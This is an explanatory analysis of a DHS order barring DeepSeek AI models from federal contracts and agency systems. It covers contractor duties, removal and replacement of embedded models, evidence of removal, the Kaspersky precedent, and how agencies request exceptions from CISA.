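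If the vendor sells through GSA under the final AI clause, it has to pass the terms on foreign control to the supplier, because the supplier handles government data. It also has to keep evidence that it vetted the supplier, so saying it did not ask would be a much weaker answer than under the FASCSA clause alone.

Even if the vendor replaced the model within days, it would still have to report, because the duty covers products it provided in the past as well as those it provides now.

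### Staff who use a DeepSeek coding tool on federal work

Suppose programmers at a consulting firm use a coding assistant connected to DeepSeek's API to build a grants database for a civilian agency. The agency receives only the finished code, not the assistant.

The firm is using an excluded source's service to perform a federal contract. Once the order applies to that contract, this is a clear violation under any of the three readings of the third-party phrase. If the assistant instead runs R1 from a US host or on the firm's own server, the firm is very probably still using a product that DeepSeek produced, and the clause has no exception for safe uses.

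The GSA clause probably does not apply, because the firm uses the assistant internally and does not deliver it. The FASCSA clause's ban is wider in this respect, so a firm that checked only GSA's new AI rules could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do.

The firm should check which model its programmers' tools use, not just which tools they have. Settings and API bills will usually show this. The check should also cover personal accounts and laptops, because the clause concerns what the firm uses in its work and makes no exception for equipment an employee owns.

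The reporting duty is harder to apply to past use. If one of the programmers stopped using DeepSeek in May 2026, two months before DHS issued the order, the firm did nothing wrong at the time. But the duty covers any product from an excluded source that the firm "used during contract performance", and the contract is still running. Read literally, that wording requires a report. It would be prudent to file a short one stating when the use ended and whether any agency data went to DeepSeek.

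The clause does not require the firm to rewrite the code, because the firm itself produced and delivered the database. A security review, particularly of the parts that handle passwords and access rights, would be more proportionate.

The same programmers can still use DeepSeek on a project for a private bank if they keep the two projects separate. A large firm with separate federal staff could do this fairly easily. A small firm whose programmers switch between projects several times a day may find it cheaper to ban DeepSeek company-wide than to prove which tool wrote which line of code.

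## Removing or replacing a product, or seeking an exception

An agency that finds a product running a DeepSeek model must remove the product "immediately" or seek an exception. DHS set no later deadline. Bot Mutiny's account of the order mentions no required removal method and no duty to report when removal is done, and EconoTimes notes that DHS gave no cost estimate.

"Immediately" can hardly mean the same day for every product. An administrator can block DeepSeek's API in an afternoon, but a vendor may need months to rebuild a product around another model. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Mullin allowed for this by suggesting precautions for the time between the order and "full removal". An agency should therefore start at once, stop the riskiest uses first and finish as quickly as it can.

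### Precautions during removal

DHS encouraged but did not require agencies to monitor traffic, keep fuller logs, control outgoing data and flag unusual activity while they remove DeepSeek products.

Suppose an agency's own server runs a search tool that calls DeepSeek's API. Traffic records show when the tool contacted DeepSeek and how much data it sent. If the agency also logs the prompts, it can later identify which documents the tool sent. A data filter can block messages that contain Social Security numbers, and an alert can warn staff if the tool sends ten times its usual volume at 3 a.m.

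These steps are less useful for a US-hosted copy, because its traffic goes to an American cloud company and looks normal. In that case, the agency would gain more by limiting what the model can do, for instance by removing an agent's permission to send email or run programs. That would also reduce the damage from the hijacking attacks that CAISI tested.

Precautions cannot bring back data that DeepSeek already has, so the agency should find out what its employees sent and replace any passwords or access keys in the prompts. Programmers are especially likely to have pasted some in with their code.

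### Four ways to deal with the product

An agency can block DeepSeek's service, switch off the DeepSeek model, have the vendor substitute another model or retire the whole product.

Blocking is the fastest option and a sensible first step for any product that calls DeepSeek's API, because it stops the flow of data to China before anyone decides what to do about the product. But a block on the agency's network does not affect a tool that runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor has to cut that tool's connection to DeepSeek. Blocking also leaves the software in place, so a tool on a laptop could reach DeepSeek again when its user works from home, unless the agency also cancels the tool's API key.

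Switching off the DeepSeek model suits products that offer several models. It costs little, and employees keep the product. The most likely failure is that the product switches back to DeepSeek automatically. Vendors often give their software a list of models to try in order, in case one is overloaded. If DeepSeek is removed from the menu but stays third on that list, the product might still use it months later, when the first two models are unavailable. The agency can ask the vendor to make those two models unavailable during a test. The product should then show an error message or use another permitted model.

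GSA can quickly remove a developer from a government-wide catalogue. When President Trump told agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA announced the same day that it was removing the company from its main set of shared contracts and from USAi.gov, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. But agencies can also reach a developer's models through their own cloud accounts or through vendors, and someone has to find and close each of those routes separately.

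Replacing the model is the natural choice when an agency wants to keep a product that cannot work without one. A vendor that rents its model may need to change only one line in a settings file. A vendor that has trained an adapter for R1 has more work, because the adapter will not fit a model with different dimensions. The vendor can train a new adapter on the same examples, but if R1 generated them, the new model would be partly distilled from DeepSeek's, which matters under the broad reading of the ban.

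Replacing a model can also leave old copies behind. Many vendors ship software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model's weights. The old container usually stays in storage after an update, and some systems return to it automatically if the new version crashes, which could bring R1 back into use. A vendor might also replace the model it calls "DeepSeek" but overlook a retrained version with another name, such as R1 1776.

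If the substitute comes from another Chinese developer, the agency might have to do the work again if Congress passes Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act.

Retiring the product makes most sense when few people use it or when the vendor won't answer questions about its models. It is also the easiest removal to prove. But the agency loses whatever the product did, and some employees may turn to unapproved tools, including DeepSeek's app on their own phones. Before retiring the product, the agency has to export any federal records in it. On the middle reading, it does not have to delete letters or summaries that a DeepSeek model wrote, because they contain no weights.

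A vendor that loses a customer this way has few legal options. Under section 1327 of FASCSA, which GovInfo reproduces, courts generally cannot review what an agency does to carry out an order. Congress made an exception for the law on contract disputes, so the vendor could still claim money it believes the agency owes, such as payment for work already done.

### Proof that the model is gone

DHS is not known to have published a standard of proof for removal. An agency could reasonably keep the following evidence for each product:

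| Action | Evidence that it worked | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Service blocked | Test connections to DeepSeek's addresses fail, and the logs show no successful ones | Phones, home networks, vendors' own connections |
| Model switched off | A rule for the whole organisation, a test request that fails, and bills and logs with no DeepSeek use | Forgotten cloud accounts, imported copies with other names |
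| Model substituted | A new AI bill of materials, a fallback test, and vendor logs that name the model behind a sample of requests | Later changes by the vendor |
| Weights deleted | A second file search, including containers, finds no match | Backups, laptops that were offline during the search |
| Product retired | Uninstallation records, cancelled accounts and keys, and the vendor's written confirmation | Copies that employees kept |

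Clean logs are weak evidence against a fallback that the product rarely uses. Suppose the product sends one request in 10,000 to DeepSeek, at random, and the agency makes 500 requests a month. The chance that a month's logs contain no DeepSeek request is

(1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.95

so the agency would see a clean month 95% of the time even if nobody had removed the fallback. The fallback test would find it in minutes.

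Backups are the hardest case. A copy of R1 in a backup is still on an agency system, but deleting one file from a sealed backup can be difficult, and the agency may have to keep the rest for legal reasons. A sensible compromise is to record which backups contain the weights, let them expire on schedule and make sure nobody restores the model from them. DHS has not publicly said whether it would accept this.

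The agency should also repeat the checks, because an update can restore a default setting and a vendor can change models again. Checking every three months would match how often contractors must look for new orders.

### Testing the replacement

A new model can break a product even if it is better overall. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on programming problems. The share of answers whose code ran exactly as the model had written it fell from 52% to 10%. A major reason was that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which a person would have ignored but which stopped the code from running automatically.

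Those were two versions of one company's model, and models from different developers can differ more. R1, for example, writes out its reasoning before its answer, so a vendor's software may include a step that removes the reasoning. With another model, that step might do nothing or delete part of the answer.

The closest public example of a federal migration also comes from the Anthropic dispute. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the State Department had switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Anthropic's technology to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The switch shows that an agency can change models quickly. Its effect on the quality of the answers is unclear because the department is not known to have published test results from before and after the change.

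An agency can compare the two models itself by giving both the same past work, but a small sample may miss a serious problem. Suppose the DeepSeek model gets an important fact wrong in 2% of benefit letters and its replacement does so in 4%. In 100 letters from each, reviewers would expect to find two errors and four, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need to check about 1,100 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled. Few offices will do that for a tool that shortens emails, but it may be worth the effort for one that affects people's benefits. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, and a new model inside an approved tool is a good reason to repeat the test.

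The replacement also needs a security test, because an American model is not automatically safer. *Beyond Direct Access* found that attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.5 than against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How long the Kaspersky removal took

When DHS banned Kaspersky's products on September 13, 2017, it gave agencies 30 days to identify the products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin removing them. After that, agencies had to report their progress to DHS every 30 days until they had finished.

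Jeanette Manfra, then a senior DHS cybersecurity official, told a House committee that by mid-November 96 of 102 agencies had reported what they found. About 15% had detected Kaspersky software. So agencies spent two months mainly finding out where the software was.

Kaspersky software inside other companies' products took longer to remove. In May 2018 the Daily Beast reported that agencies were still struggling with Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' network equipment. The wider ban, which became law in December 2017, took effect on October 1, 2018, more than a year after the DHS directive.

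Once an agency has found DeepSeek's models, they should be easier to remove than Kaspersky's products were, since a vendor can often change a model without replacing any equipment. Finding them is harder, because Kaspersky's own products carried its name and products built on DeepSeek's models may not carry DeepSeek's. If removal goes at a pace similar to Kaspersky's, agencies could still be removing embedded models in the second half of 2027.

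No public count exists to check that estimate against. As of early December 2026, neither DHS nor CISA was known to have published a progress report on DeepSeek. The secretary's first yearly review of the order could include one, but DHS might not publish the review. It is due by July 2027 if the year began on July 24.

### How an agency asks for an exception

An agency that can't remove a product in time can ask CISA for an exception, but a vendor can't. The agency must submit a written request that gives a "compelling justification", such as the order's effect on mission-critical work or on the national interest, and describes any other steps that would reduce the risk. CISA then approves or rejects it in writing.

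The FASC's general rule on exceptions, reproduced in FindLaw's *Executive agency compliance with exclusion and removal orders*, contains similar grounds. Under that rule, requests go to the official who issued the order, but DHS assigned CISA to handle them.

An agency can request an exception for the whole agency, for particular actions or types of purchase, or for a temporary period until it can comply, according to SamSearch's *FAR 4.2305—Waivers*. A temporary exception is probably the most useful here, because an agency can often show that it will replace a model but needs a few months. For agencies that follow the rewritten FAR, the rules on carrying out FASCSA orders are now in section 40.204-1, according to the Treasury Department's *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 40*.

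Some requests would be much stronger than others. An office that likes a cheap writing tool has a poor case, since many other models can do the same work. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, downloaded V4's weights for its July 2026 assessment. Those weights are very likely a DeepSeek product, so CAISI probably needs an exception to keep them. It has a very good case because it uses them to find the kind of vulnerabilities that DHS warned about, and it could offer to run them on isolated servers with invented data. CAISI is not known to have requested an exception.

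S. 765, the Senate bill on DeepSeek, instead includes exceptions for such cases. Agencies that relied on them would have to document how they reduced the risk, so CISA would not have to judge each request from scratch.

DHS did not make clear what an agency should do while it waits for a decision on an exception. Agencies must remove a product "or seek an Exception". Read literally, this means an agency can keep the product while its request is pending. Public accounts mention no deadline for CISA's decision, so a slow review could leave the product in place for a long time. In a brief about proposed legislation, the think tank FDD (2025) warned that an exemption process could become a bottleneck and that the government had a "severe shortage" of AI experts to manage waivers. CISA could face the same problem. A careful agency would cut the product's access to sensitive data until CISA decided.

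The agency should also check when its contract ends. Renewing a subscription may count as a new purchase, so an exception to the removal requirement alone might not let the agency keep the product past the renewal date.

### When the 60 days ended

Johnson mistakenly wrote that agencies must submit their requests "60 days in advance". According to the text that Bot Mutiny quotes, agencies could apply "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". DHS therefore set a single deadline for all agencies, whereas a rule about advance notice would let an agency apply at any time.

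Sixty days from July 24 ended on September 22, four weeks before the Federal Register published the order on October 20. Sixty days from publication would end on December 19. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the period relates to the July date. The text still supports September 22.

DHS used the same word, issuance, for the start of the purchase ban. If issuance meant publication, agencies would have had no duties under the order between July and October, and the release date in the signed document would have had no purpose. Congress also distinguished issuance from publication. Section 1323, which GovInfo reproduces, requires the official who issues an order to notify the company "upon issuance", whether or not the order is ever published. The Acronis order also took effect before it was published, about ten weeks earlier according to Morgan Lewis.

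Only agencies can apply for an exception, and DHS addressed the order to them, so they had their 60 days unless DHS failed to send it to some of them. This weakens the best argument for December 19, which is that it is unfair to hold people to a deadline in an order they have not seen. That argument would be strong if vendors could apply.

Still, an agency that needs an exception loses nothing by applying before December 19. That is a Saturday, so it should send the request by Friday, December 18.

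### An agency that finds a model late

The September deadline is hardest on agencies that discover an embedded model after it has passed. In the earlier example, the vendor of the Treasury's document search tool learned on December 1 that the tool's summary feature runs DeepSeek-V3.2. The Treasury could not have asked for an exception in September because it did not know then that the tool used the model.

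The Treasury may not need an exception. If the vendor can switch off the tool's summaries and leave its search working, the Treasury can comply within days and wait for a substitute. If the tool cannot work without the model, the Treasury should limit the tool's access to sensitive documents and send CISA a late request for a temporary exception. The request should explain when the department learned of the model, why the department's earlier search missed it, and when the vendor will replace it.

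CISA probably has the power to accept a late request, because the 60-day limit comes from the order and the FASC's general rule on exceptions sets no deadline. DHS could also change the order to give agencies more time. FindLaw's *Issuing removal orders and exclusion orders and other related activities* explains that an official may modify an order as long as the change does not make it apply more broadly, and a longer period for exceptions would not do that. But neither DHS nor CISA has to act, and until one of them does, the Treasury would still have to remove the tool.

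How CISA treats such requests is unknown. As of early December 2026, neither CISA nor any agency was known to have announced an exception.
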